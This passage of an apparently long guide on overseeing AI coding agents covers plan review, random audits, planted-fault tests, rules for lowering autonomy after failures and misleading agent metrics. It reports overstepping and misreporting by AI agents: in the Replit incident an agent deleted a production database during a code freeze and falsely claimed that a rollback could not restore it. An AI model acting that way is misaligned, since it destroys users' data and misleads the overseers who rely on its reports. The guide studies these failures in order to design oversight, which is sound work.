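People can also make one decision about a whole piece of work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a position paper on human oversight, recommends that the agent finish a logical unit and then present all the related changes together. If the shop changes its delivery times, the engineer could see the 20 affected help pages side by side and notice that one still has the old time, which she might miss if she approved each edit separately. This works only for actions the team can undo, because the agent has already done the work by the time she reviews it. The group of changes can also be too large. In the survey of 203 developers, 55% said that large changes or changes to many files were difficult to review.

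Engineers should have some protected time for the decisions still left to them. Parasuraman and colleagues' result suggests that an engineer who spends half an hour only reviewing will catch more than one who reviews between messages. Yu and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too many of an agent's changes. A team of three can't rotate much, and a new reviewer is less useful if they don't know the code.

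### Reviewing the plan

Reviewing a plan is a good way to catch a misunderstanding before the agent builds on it. In the survey of 203 developers, 65% stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 54% because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% stepped in because it was about to run a risky command. A short plan would reveal many of the mistakes that developers most often correct.

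Reviewing an agent's plan won't reveal what the agent does afterwards. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that experienced developers treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for the work that follows. Half of the surveyed developers had intervened because an agent changed more than they had asked for, which an agent can do without exceeding its permissions. The team can have the agent list the files it expects to edit, then automatically flag any other files in the finished change. This check would miss unexpected edits to the listed files.

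An accurate plan can also contain the fault. A plan for the shop's password-reset links would have described the edit that the agent made and given a reviewer no reason to think about login codes. The position paper also suggests that reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's, which might have helped here. An engineer who first had to list what else might depend on the time limit could have remembered the login codes. This takes effort every time, so it makes most sense for task classes such as authentication, where a missed dependency can do serious harm.

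### Auditing a random sample

In a random audit, a second person carefully reviews some changes that have already passed. The choice has to be random, because an auditor who picks suspicious changes will learn little about the rest.

Audits work well where faults are fairly common. The agent in the earlier example has faults in 15% of its authentication changes, and reviewers catch two-thirds of them. Of 100 changes, reviewers stop 10 faulty ones and merge the other 90, including 5 with faults. If an auditor examines 45 of the 90 and finds 2 faults, the team can estimate that about 4 got through. The estimated catch rate is then 10 out of 14, or 71%. This is close to the real rate of 67%, but with so few faults it could easily have been further off. The estimate will also tend to be too high if the auditor misses faults.

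The same approach is nearly useless for the help pages, where one change in 500 has a fault. An auditor who checked 10 changes a week would find one fault a year on average. The auditor can still ask reviewers what they checked and compare their answers with the change, which may reveal careless review even when the code is sound.

Yu and colleagues suggest auditing reviewers who have approved a long run of changes without objection. An excellent agent could also lead to such a run, so the run is a reason to check the reviews but not evidence that the reviewer has done anything wrong.

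### Planting known faults

When real faults are rare, a team can plant some. Airports have long done this with Threat Image Projection, which adds a fake gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener learns immediately that the threat was fake. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training.

The shop could do something similar with a test queue of pull requests in a copy of its repository that can't affect the live site. It could take 20 old changes that turned out to be faulty, restore the faults, and mix them with 60 sound changes. Without the sound changes, a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Engineers would review a few from the queue each day, knowing that some contained faults but not which, and would see the correct answer after each decision.

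Suppose they catch 14 of the 20, a catch rate of 70%. With so few faults, the Wilson interval is wide, from 48% to 85%. The team can still use the rate to make its first estimate of what its ordinary reviews miss. If reviewers found 7 real faults last month and that was 70% of them, there were 10 in total and 3 got through. Across the interval, the number that got through would range from about 1 to about 8.

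The team should also look at which kinds of faults reviewers missed. If reviewers caught 9 of 10 wrong facts on help pages but only 5 of 10 changes with a side effect in another file, the overall catch rate of 70% would be misleading for both kinds of fault.

People may read more carefully in a test queue than on a busy workday, so the result probably shows what they can catch at their best. To measure everyday attention, the team would have to mix planted changes into the ordinary review list and ensure the system can never merge them. Anthropic's experiment used a safe version of this idea for permission prompts by changing only the text people saw.

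Planted faults may also make people better at finding real ones, though the evidence is mixed. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the ordinary displays. Students found more of these Ts when the researchers added either 50 displays that all had a known T or a block of 50 in which half did, and gave feedback after each display. In another experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the researchers had planted it, and there was little evidence of any benefit for a kind they never planted. If a team planted only spelling mistakes, its reviewers might not get better at finding other kinds of mistake.

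Extra vigilance could also lead a software team to send back more sound changes. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven attempts to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also produced more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen. For login code, the shop might do better to pay for a second reviewer.

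The scores can also become a form of surveillance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that employers might use such data to judge performance, and that people may start aiming for a good score instead of what the score is meant to measure. An engineer whose bonus depends on catching planted faults will learn to recognise them, perhaps by their old dates or familiar wording. The team can reduce these risks by reporting only combined results and replacing the planted changes regularly.

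Before running the test, the team should decide what it will do if the catch rate is low. It could try easier remedies first, such as fewer prompts and protected time for review, and then test again. If people still catch only one dangerous command in twenty, the team should stop counting their approval as a safeguard and either remove the agent's permission to run those commands or make sure the team can undo the damage.

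## Lowering the ceiling after a failure and rebuilding trust

The online shop's rule for help pages sets out how the agent can earn a higher cap but doesn't cover lowering it. Suppose the agent now merges 200 corrections a week, and one of them gives customers the wrong returns address. A dozen parcels go astray before anyone notices, and someone wants to switch the agent off. Experiments suggest that people judge poorly whether to keep using a machine when they have just seen it make a mistake.

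### What one visible failure does to trust

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence, from five experiments with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people used application data to predict how well MBA students had done. Some practised on 15 students and saw how accurate their own forecasts were, some saw how accurate a statistical model was, and the rest saw both or neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, earning $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual result.

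The model's forecasts were more accurate than people's in every experiment. People's forecasts had 15–29% more error in the student task and 90–97% more in another task, ranking US states by airline passengers. Yet in all four experiments that tested this, people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it, even though 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts had seen the model do better. Seeing the human's larger errors didn't significantly reduce the share who chose the human.

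In the first experiment, participants also estimated how often each forecaster would come within five percentiles. The average bonuses show how often each one really did:

| Forecaster | Estimate by people who saw no forecasts | Estimate by people who saw the model's | Estimate by people who saw both | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 47% | 28% | 37% | 18% |
| The participant | 37% | 33% | 32% | 14% |

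People had expected far too much of the model, so they were right to lower their opinion of it. But they wrongly left their opinion of themselves almost unchanged. Those who had seen only the model's forecasts came to believe they could forecast better than the model.

People don't necessarily start out averse to algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, participants who had seen no forecasts also had more confidence in the model than in the human.

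An explanation can restore reliance after an error. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003), students decided whether slides of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, with advice from an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation also increased unwarranted reliance. An engineer who convincingly explains a coding agent's failure can therefore get colleagues to rely on the agent again without fixing the problem.

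These were simple aids, and Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to accept or reject the model's forecasts as a whole. A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, 2020), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Engineers can edit an agent's code, so they may be more forgiving. But some users of the team agent that Qadri and colleagues studied remained wary long after its early mistakes.

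### When giving up on an agent is a mistake

Abandoning an agent is a mistake if the alternative is worse. If the agent gets 0.2% of help pages wrong and the shop's own staff get 1% wrong, going back to staff would produce five times as many errors. But a team rarely has to choose between the two, because it can keep the agent and have a person review its changes. Review may well reduce the number of errors, so the team must decide whether the improvement is worth the reviewers' time.

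How much one failure should change a team's mind depends on what the team learns from it. If an agent correcting addresses gets one wrong in 200, that is close to what the team should expect, so it is weak evidence that the agent has got worse. But if the agent deletes customer records from the live database, the team has learned that nothing prevents it from doing so. The team should then remove the agent's access immediately, even if a thousand earlier sessions passed without a deletion.

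People also tend to lose more trust over mistakes on tasks they find easy. This can mislead a team, because agents' skills are so uneven that an agent that makes a silly error in a help page may still be good at repairing tests.

### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells an online service in which people build software by instructing an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was testing it in a 12-day experiment when the agent deleted his production database during a code freeze. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told him that a rollback wouldn't restore the data. Lemkin later wrote, in a post that LatestLY quotes, that the rollback had worked.

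Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted responsibility, calling the deletion "unacceptable" and saying it should never have been possible. At the time, Replit used the same database for previews, testing and production, as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* explains. An agent experimenting with an unfinished program could therefore destroy live data. Masad announced that Replit was separating the databases automatically, improving rollbacks and building a mode in which the agent could only plan. He also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem, NDTV reports.

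People disagreed about how serious the incident was and how much of it was the user's fault. The Stack thought the reaction was overblown and criticised Lemkin for accepting the agent's claim about the rollback. Lemkin said the program was a demo, though he had lost about 100 hours of work. The shared database would still have exposed a real business to the same risk, so neither point justifies it.

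Replit now states in its documentation that the agent can't modify the production database. This is a good response because it removes the dangerous access and leaves the agent free to write code. But when a user publishes a program, Replit applies any changes the agent has made to the structure of the development database, including deleted tables and columns, to the production database. A user who publishes without checking those changes could lose data.

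### Amazon's outages and the disputed sign-off rule

Amazon's case is harder to interpret, because the company rejects much of the reporting. It concerns two separate parts of the business.

In December 2025, a fault interrupted Cost Explorer, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* that the interruption lasted 13 hours and came after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. A senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and that the result was "entirely foreseeable".

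Amazon attributes the interruption to a misconfigured role that gave an engineer broader permissions than expected. It says this could have happened with any tool, and denies the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage. The two accounts of the December fault are compatible, since an agent can cause damage that excessive permissions made possible. Amazon confirms that it made peer review mandatory for production access in response.

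The second case is Amazon's retail site, which had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. In one, shoppers couldn't check out for six hours, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The Financial Times reported that a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied that this requirement exists.

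Amazon also says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the outages. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but the phrase was removed before the meeting.

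The evidence of a broader change is firmer. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes internal documents announcing temporary restrictions on about 335 critical retail systems. Engineers had to document their changes and get two reviews before deployment. A Business Insider extract in Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* reports that in some of the failures, a rule requiring two people to authorise changes was missing or bypassed.

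If so, two reviews were a better remedy than a rule about AI. The wiki incident also shows that a ceiling on agents' own changes isn't enough, since a person carried out the bad advice. The weakness of a 90-day reset is that it ends on a set date. Amazon said it was building more durable safeguards in the meantime, and a team in the same position should test the new safeguards before it lifts the temporary ones.

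### Stopping the right work and finding the cause

After a failure, the team should first undo the change and turn off automatic approval for the affected task class. If the shop's agent breaks a help page, for example, it can keep updating dependencies under the existing rules. The team should turn off automatic approval for other classes only if they share the likely cause, such as a new model or an account with too many permissions. It should also check recent changes in the affected class for the same mistake.

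An agent's explanation of its own failure is poor evidence of the cause. Tom's Hardware reports that Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", but the same agent was wrong about the rollback. Logs are better evidence, and so is running the original request several times on a copy of the old code.

| What failed | How the team can tell | What to do before restoring the ceiling |
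|---|---|---|
| The agent | It often repeats the fault on fresh runs, even with clear instructions | Change the model or the task, then test it on old requests |
| The instructions | The fault disappears when someone corrects the request or a document the agent relied on | Correct the source and find other work that used it |
| The tests | The faulty change passed all of them | Add a test that the faulty version fails and the repaired one passes |
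| The reviewer | The fault was visible in the change, but the reviewer approved it | Reduce the reviewer's load or choose someone who knows the code |
| The permissions | The agent reached something the task didn't require | Remove the access and try the forbidden action in a safe copy |

More than one of these can fail at once. With the password-reset links, both the agent and the tests missed the effect on login codes. Telling the agent to be more careful might help next time, but a new test would catch the fault whoever made it.

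### A rule for lowering the ceiling

The team should decide how far to lower the ceiling before anything goes wrong, as Vercel did with its stop conditions and Meta with RADAR's blocklist, because it may not judge the agent fairly in the middle of an incident. The shop could add these rules to the one that raised its cap from 10 automatic merges a day to 40:

| Event | New ceiling for help pages | What restores the old one |
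|---|---|---|
| One revert in a week | No change | Not applicable |
| Two reverts in a week | 10 a day, immediately | An engineer reads both changes and finds unrelated causes, neither of them still active |
| Three reverts in a week, or two in each of two consecutive weeks | No automatic approval | A fix, then 475 new requests with no more than one fault |
| Any change that exposes customer data or stops customers from buying | No automatic approval | A barrier that prevents the same harm, then the same new count |

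If the two reverts share a cause, the cap stays at 10 until the team has fixed that cause and the agent has passed a new count. Any fault that people catch while reviewing the changes also counts against the agent. Several reverts from a single request count as one.

Under these rules, the shop can lower the ceiling in minutes but needs weeks to raise it again. At 200 requests a week, the agent would take almost two and a half weeks to complete 475 requests, and the shop would then wait four more weeks for late faults to appear. The difference is reasonable because showing that faults are rare takes hundreds of good changes, while a few bad ones are enough to suggest otherwise.

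Lowering the cap needlessly and lowering it too late also do unequal harm. If the shop lowers the cap to 10 without good reason, someone has to review 30 more corrections a day, which takes an hour at two minutes each. If the shop leaves the cap at 40 when the fault rate has risen to 5%, customers get about two wrong pages a day. With login code, a delay could do far more harm.

### Two reverts in a week

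Suppose the agent's fault rate on help pages is 0.2%. With 200 corrections a week, the shop should expect 0.4 reverts on average. This week the shop had two, five times the average.

The Poisson distribution gives the chance of each number of rare, independent events when their average is known. With an average of 0.4, the chance of no reverts is e^(−0.4), or 67%, and the chance of exactly one is 0.4 times that, or 27%. The chance of two or more is what remains:

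1 − e^(−0.4) × (1 + 0.4) = 0.06

| Reverts in the week | Chance if the fault rate is still 0.2% | Chance if it has risen to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 14% |
| Exactly one | 27% | 27% |
| Two or more | 6% | 59% |
| Three or more | 0.8% | 32% |

The probability that the agent is fine differs from the 6% because it also depends on what the team believed before the week began. Exactly two reverts are about five times as likely at a fault rate of 1% as at 0.2%. If the team had thought there was a 5% chance that the rate had risen to 1%, it should now think the chance is about 21%. If the team had put the chance at one in three because the vendor had just replaced the model, it should now put it at about 72%.

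The shop should undo both changes, lower the cap to 10 and have an engineer read the two changes that day. The cap can return to 40 the next morning if one error is a misspelt product name, the other is an old delivery price, and neither the model nor the instructions have changed. If both errors come from the same outdated price list, the engineer should correct the list and look for other pages that used it.

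The engineer should also check whether 0.4 was the right number of reverts to expect. If she missed last week's reading and reviewed two weeks of changes together, she should have expected 0.8, and two or more would happen 19% of the time. The assumed revert rate of 0.2% could also have been too low from the start. At a true rate of 0.5%, which is still within the 1% that the shop agreed to tolerate, two or more reverts would occur in about one week in four.

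Even if nothing is wrong with the agent, the shop will have about three such weeks a year. If each leads to two days at the lower cap, that is about six hours of extra review, which is reasonable for an early warning. Removing automatic approval and starting a new count each time would require much more review, because each count takes more than six weeks and the agent would spend over a third of the year under full review.

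False alarms also become more common as a team adds task classes. With ten classes like this one, at least one would have two or more reverts in 47% of weeks by chance alone. Engineers who get a false alarm about every other week will soon stop investigating alarms. A team with that many low-risk classes could wait for three reverts before lowering a ceiling, while still reading every reverted change and stopping immediately if one is serious.

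## Why the same number means different things in different organisations

The shop's rules compare the agent with its own record. A manager may also want to compare the shop with other companies, and the obvious figure to use is the share of changes that merge without a human reviewer. At Intercom, which makes customer service software, that share is 19%. It is 58% at Vercel and 60% at Meta. On these figures, Meta seems to trust its automatic reviewers about three times as much as Intercom does.

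### Three approval rates

That ranking is meaningless because each company took its percentage of a different total:

| Company | Approved automatically | Out of what |
|---|---|---|
| Intercom | 19.2% | All pull requests in its two main codebases |
| Vercel | 58% | All pull requests in one website codebase, by its own account, though its trial results fit low-risk changes better |
| Meta | 60% | Changes that were eligible under RADAR's rules |

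Intercom's AI evaluates 60% of pull requests and approves 19.2% of all pull requests, or about 32% of those it evaluates. Both are approval rates for the same system in the same period. Meta's figure is 60% of eligible changes, so converting it to a share of all changes requires knowing how many were eligible. It would be 15% of all changes if a quarter were eligible, which is lower than Intercom's 19.2%, and 48% if four-fifths were.

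Even if all three companies used the same total, their rates would still depend on the work. Suppose two teams automatically approve every documentation change and nothing else. If documentation makes up 60% of one team's changes and 20% of the other's, the first team's approval rate will be three times the second's, although they have the same rule and may trust the agent equally. Many of Meta's eligible changes come from tools that repeat a narrow job thousands of times, and few companies have much work like that.

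### Intercom's revert rates

Intercom's chief technology officer, Darragh Curran, began with the goal of doubling productivity across the whole research and development organisation within 12 months, and the company says it managed this in nine. Code review had become one of the biggest bottlenecks, and Intercom worried that engineers short of time would start approving changes after only a glance.

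One organisation built a review agent made up of several sub-agents. One checks whether the problem description is clear, another checks whether the code does what the description says, and others look for logic errors or safety concerns. The agent also traces how a change affects the rest of the code. In a test on old pull requests, it flagged a one-line wording change that looked harmless, and engineers found that the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere. The agent does not approve large changes, and any engineer can ask for a human review instead.

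The pilot of just over 100 changes, which had no reverts, cut the 75th-percentile approval time, within which three-quarters of changes get approved, by a factor of between 6 and 16. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, 497 changes went live that Claude had written and the review agent had approved. Intercom doesn't give a revert rate for those 497, which would have been the most direct evidence. It compares code by author instead:

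| Share of changes reverted | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Backend (code that runs on the company's servers) | 0.53% | 5.39% |
| Frontend (what users see) | 0.22% | 2.00% |

Intercom's table compares authors rather than reviewers, so it is not direct evidence for Intercom's conclusion that its agent's standards are at least as high as those of human reviewers. Agents were involved in over 93% of pull requests, and only about 19% of all pull requests were approved automatically, so people must have approved roughly four-fifths of the agents' work. If the 0.53% covers all AI-written backend code, it mostly describes code that a person approved. If it covers only code that the AI approved, it excludes the large and doubtful changes that the AI had already turned away.

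The tenfold gap between human and AI authors could also have explanations other than better code, such as the mix of tasks. Suppose engineers write 1,000 backend changes, of which 900 are routine and have a revert rate of 0.5%, while 100 are difficult and have a rate of 5.4%. That makes about 10 reverts. Agents then take over the routine changes and do them as well as the engineers did. The AI-written rate is now 0.5% and the human-written rate is 5.4%, but there are still about 10 reverts per 1,000 changes.

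Engineers also affect which changes of the same kind count as the agent's. If an agent fails twice at a change, the engineer may throw its work away and write the code herself. The change then counts as human-written, although it may be unusually likely to go wrong.

The revert rate also depends on what people do when they find a fault. Code at Intercom reaches customers an average of 12 minutes after merging, and the engineer who shipped it is expected to watch it and be ready to roll it back. Suppose 5% of engineers' changes and 5% of an agent's changes are faulty. If engineers revert nine in ten of their own faulty changes but only one in ten of the agent's, and have the agent patch the rest of its own, the revert rates will be 4.5% and 0.5%. Intercom's engineers may not behave like this, but the company's figures can't rule it out.

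It is hard for a company to use another company's limit on reverts. Vercel planned to end its trial if the revert rate exceeded 5.1%, and the rate for Intercom's human-written backend code was already above that. Intercom's engineers may write worse code than Vercel's, do riskier work, or undo changes sooner.

Intercom's downtime is better evidence. Downtime caused by faulty code changes fell by 35% while the number of deployments doubled, so downtime per deployment fell by about two-thirds. This covers all code, whoever wrote it, so moving easy work from people to agents could not have produced the fall. Other improvements over those months could have. For example, faster rollback would reduce downtime without reducing faults. Intercom also points out that people had approved every product change that caused an outage in the past, but this is to be expected because people approved all the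 changes then.

### Two teams that reject 3% of proposals

The override rate, the share of an agent's proposals that people reject or correct, has a similar problem. If reviewers never object to sound work, then:

override rate = fault rate × catch rate

The share of proposals that are faulty and slip through is the fault rate multiplied by the share of faults that reviewers miss. Two teams can have the same override rate and very different results:

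| | Careful team | Inattentive team |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty proposals | 3.3% | 20% |
| Faults that reviewers catch | 90% | 15% |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Proposals that are faulty and slip through | 0.3% | 17% |

The first team rarely intervenes because the agent rarely errs, while the second rarely notices the agent's errors. A director who saw only the two override rates might give both agents the same freedom, although the second team accepts about 50 times as many faults. The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts is ambiguous for the same reason.

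A trend in the override rate is no easier to interpret. Suppose 10% of proposals are faulty and reviewers catch 60% of them, for an override rate of 6%. If the agent improves and its fault rate halves, the override rate falls to 3% and the share of proposals with a missed fault falls from 4% to 2%. If the reviewers get tired and their catch rate halves instead, the override rate also falls to 3%, but the share with a missed fault rises to 7%.

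A team can estimate its fault rate by measuring the catch rate with planted faults and dividing the override rate by it. For the inattentive team, 3% divided by 15% gives a fault rate of 20%. But the estimate is sensitive to the measured catch rate. If those reviewers tried harder during the test and caught 30%, the team would estimate a fault rate of 10% and think that reviewers had missed faults in only 7% of proposals.

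Unnecessary rejections also make the override rate harder to interpret. If 1% of proposals are faulty, and reviewers catch all of those but also reject 2% of the sound ones, the override rate is again 3%, but two-thirds of the rejections are mistakes or matters of taste.

A high override rate isn't necessarily bad either. Meta built an agent to repair failing tests, and in three months it published nearly 1,600 changes. Engineers accepted and landed 25.5% of them. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) takes this as a sign that the agent produces good solutions and that its filters stop poor ones before engineers see them. This rate alone can't establish both, because a weak agent with a strict filter could also reach one in four. But the tool could still be useful. If an engineer spends ten minutes on each proposed repair, she spends about 40 minutes for each one she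 accepts, which saves her time if writing the repair herself would have taken two hours.

### Acceptance and retention

Engineers can also accept code and then delete it. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026), a review of 35 surveys, lists a study in which professional developers accepted 82% of an assistant's suggestions but retained 52%. The study appears to be *Trust Dynamics in AI-Assisted Development* (Sabouri, Eibl and colleagues, 2025). The review's figures are second-hand, and AI models extracted them and people then checked them, so they are better as an illustration than as a benchmark.

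Even these two figures, 82% accepted and 52% kept, are ambiguous unless we know what the 52% is a share of. If it is a share of all suggestions, developers later dropped 30 of every 82 suggestions they accepted. If it is a share of accepted suggestions, they kept only about 43% of all suggestions.

Other retention figures vary widely, partly because studies define "kept" differently. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) called initial acceptance misleading, since users can accept a suggestion and then delete or heavily rewrite it. It counted a suggestion only if the user then edited less than half of it, and 49.1% qualified. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026) counted an accepted completion only if it survived intact in the final code. Just 13.7% did, and programmers discarded 62.2% altogether.

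Writers in the same study kept 92.8% of the text that AI inserted. They may have checked less, because prose doesn't fail a test when it is wrong, or they may have chosen short, suitable suggestions in the first place. *SWE-chat* (2026) leaves the same question open for coding agents. Users committed 59.4% of the code that agents produced, and 65.0% in "vibe coding" sessions, in which the agent writes nearly all the code. The vibe coders may have got better code or looked at it less closely. Some of the uncommitted code was also the agent's first draft, which it replaced before the user made any decision.

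Users can be satisfied with AI even when they discard much of the code it generates. Vukovic and colleagues surveyed 57 people at a technology company. Many kept only 25% to 50% of the AI-generated code, but 88% said AI made them more productive. Code they rejected may still have helped, for example by showing them which library to use.

Published studies disagree about whether merged code written by agents lasts longer than people's before someone changes it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) investigates how much of this disagreement comes from differences in measurement. It analyses 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 88 ways, varying choices such as whether to count lines or whole pull requests, and whether to compare code within each project or across all of them.

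People modified code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, later than human code. The choices changed the size of this difference but almost never its direction. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the choices. When every line counted as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses across projects found that people modified Devin's code sooner than human code. Only 3 did once Rahman and colleagues allowed for lines in the same project tending to change together. No analysis within projects found a difference.

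The reason for a change is also hard to measure. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) found that lines of code written by agents received corrective maintenance, such as bug fixes, at a 49% higher rate than lines written by humans. Rahman and colleagues applied what appears to be that study's design to their own data and found that the result depended on how they labelled each change as a fix or something else.

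Engineers may leave code alone because it works, because nobody uses the feature, or because nobody understands the code well enough to change it, so long survival doesn't prove quality.

### Merge rates on GitHub

Merge rates for agents' pull requests are easy to collect from public projects, and studies often use them to rank agents. Copilot's rate depends heavily on which pull requests the researchers counted:

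| Copilot pull requests | Merged |
|---|---|
| A large collection from 2025, across types of task | 45% |
| Infrastructure changes in which Copilot opened the pull request | 70.3% |
| Public projects tracked in 2026 | 80.5% |
| Infrastructure changes in which a developer submitted Copilot's work | 86.6% |

The first rate comes from *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), the third from Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), and the other two from *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026). Copilot may have improved between the first data collection and the others, but that wouldn't explain the 16-point gap between the two rates for infrastructure. A developer who submits Copilot's work under her own name has probably checked it and discarded the failures, and reviewers may also judge it more leniently because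 it comes from her. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) likewise found in 40,214 pull requests that the submitter's attributes mattered most to whether a pull request was merged, both for agents' work and for people's.

The choice of projects can even reverse a comparison. Barrak and colleagues studied 349,156 pull requests that changed infrastructure files, which define a system's servers, networks and access rights. They call an agent "silent" if its work arrives under someone else's account and only traces in the commits reveal it. Overall, projects merged 87.4% of silent agents' pull requests and 78.9% of people's. Within the same projects, however, silent agents' pull requests were 4.0 percentage points less likely to merge than people's, after adjusting for size, tool and month.

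Both results can be true because silent agents were more common in projects that merge almost everything. Those projects merged 86.2% of people's pull requests too, compared with 75.6% elsewhere. An invented example with two projects shows how the reversal works:

| | Lenient project | Strict project | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's pull requests merged | 225 of 250 (90%) | 525 of 750 (70%) | 750 of 1,000 (75%) |
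| Agents' pull requests merged | 774 of 900 (86%) | 66 of 100 (66%) | 840 of 1,000 (84%) |

The agents do worse in each project but better overall, because 90% of their work went to the lenient one. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A company that compared its teams could be misled in the same way if its most enthusiastic users of agents also had the most lenient reviewers.

Whether agents appear to do better than people also depends on which pull requests are counted as human. Barrak and colleagues found that projects merged 76.3% of the pull requests openly marked as an agent's work, slightly less than the 78.9% they merged from people. Automated bots, which mostly submit routine updates, opened about a third of the pull requests that appeared to come from people, and projects merged only 51.8% of the bots' pull requests. If the study had counted everything not openly marked as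 an agent's work as human, the human merge rate would have been about 71%, and the openly marked agents would have appeared to have a higher rate than people.

An unmerged pull request has not necessarily been rejected. Newer versions had replaced about 70% of the bots' unmerged updates. An estimated 29% of people's unmerged pull requests were never meant to be merged. Maintainers had explicitly rejected only about 3% of the unmerged pull requests from silent agents and 6% of those from openly marked agents, although most had no stated reason for not being merged.

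Larger projects seem to accept a smaller share of agents' changes. *Merged, Not Measured* found that small repositories accepted 64% of agents' performance fixes, medium ones 61% and large ones 44%. Large projects may review changes more strictly, or their code may be harder to speed up.

A merged pull request may not have had an independent reviewer at all. Amplifying compared merge rates with how often someone other than the author had reviewed the merged changes:

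| Agent | Pull requests merged | Merged changes with a human reviewer | Median time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 91.5% | 33.3% | 25 minutes |
| OpenAI Codex | 87.1% | 38.7% | 11 minutes |
| GitHub Copilot | 80.5% | 78.3% | 43 minutes |
| Cursor | 66.4% | 87.5% | 4.3 hours |
| Devin | 61.3% | 41.7% | 17 minutes |
| Jules | 43.3% | 37.5% | 1.2 hours |

Claude Code has the highest merge rate, 91.5%, and the lowest review rate, so its merge rate clearly doesn't measure how often independent reviewers approved its changes. Amplifying goes too far in saying that this combination means the agent merges its own work, since a developer may read her own agent's change and merge it without recording a review. The review figures cover only 230 merged changes across all six agents, so small differences between agents mean little.

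### When a measure becomes a target

Numbers can mislead because people measured different things, and they can become more misleading once someone is rewarded for them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. LeadDev reports that some engineering leaders set targets for how often developers accept AI suggestions, and warns that developers may then accept suggestions just to keep the figure high. An engineer can accept a suggestion with one keystroke and then delete it, so the rate could double without any change in the finished code.

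In 2026, some technology companies ranked employees by their use of tokens, the small units of text that AI vendors charge for. Supporters saw this as a necessary push for sceptical developers, according to *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026). An engineer can climb such a ranking by having an agent do the same job three times. According to a slide in *From tokenmaxxing to trusted throughput* (Hong, 2026), Amazon shut down its ranking, KiroRank, after employees chased the score. Hong suggests using the data only to spot unusually low usage and ask about it.

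Scott Wu, the chief executive of Cognition, which makes Devin, thinks companies got carried away with rankings of token use and should measure output (Rogelberg, 2026, *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*). Output is closer to what a company wants, but people can inflate it too, for example by splitting one change into five.

Intercom wants AI to approve more than 50% of pull requests, which it says would remove a bottleneck that might push people into careless reviews. The agent currently evaluates 60% of pull requests and approves 32% of those. At that coverage, it would have to approve more than 83% of the changes it evaluates to reach the goal. Intercom could get there by improving the agent, having it evaluate more changes, or making it more lenient, and the overall approval rate would not show which of these had happened.

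Engineers can raise the rate as well, by splitting up their changes. Suppose a team has ten changes. Eight are large and need a person, and two are small enough for the AI to approve, so the rate is 20%. If an engineer splits one large change into four small ones that the AI approves, the rate rises to 6 out of 13, or 46%, even though the code is the same. Intercom wants engineers to make smaller changes because they are easier to check and undo, so some of that increase would be a real improvement, but it would not mean that the AI had become more than twice as trustworthy.

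Any measure in this section can become misleading when managers reward it. If they reward a low revert rate, engineers may patch a faulty change even when reverting it would be faster for customers. Reviewers may raise trivial objections, such as to variable names, if managers treat a high override rate as proof of careful review and reward it. It is safer to pair each target with a measure that would worsen if people met the target carelessly. For example, a team with a target for automatic approvals could also track the faults found in a random audit, done by someone who isn't responsible for meeting the target.

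### Six questions to ask

Six questions expose most of these problems. The table asks them of Intercom's best-known figure and of the count that the shop uses to decide whether to raise its cap on help-page corrections:

| Question | Intercom's 0.53% revert rate | The shop's help-page count |
|---|---|---|
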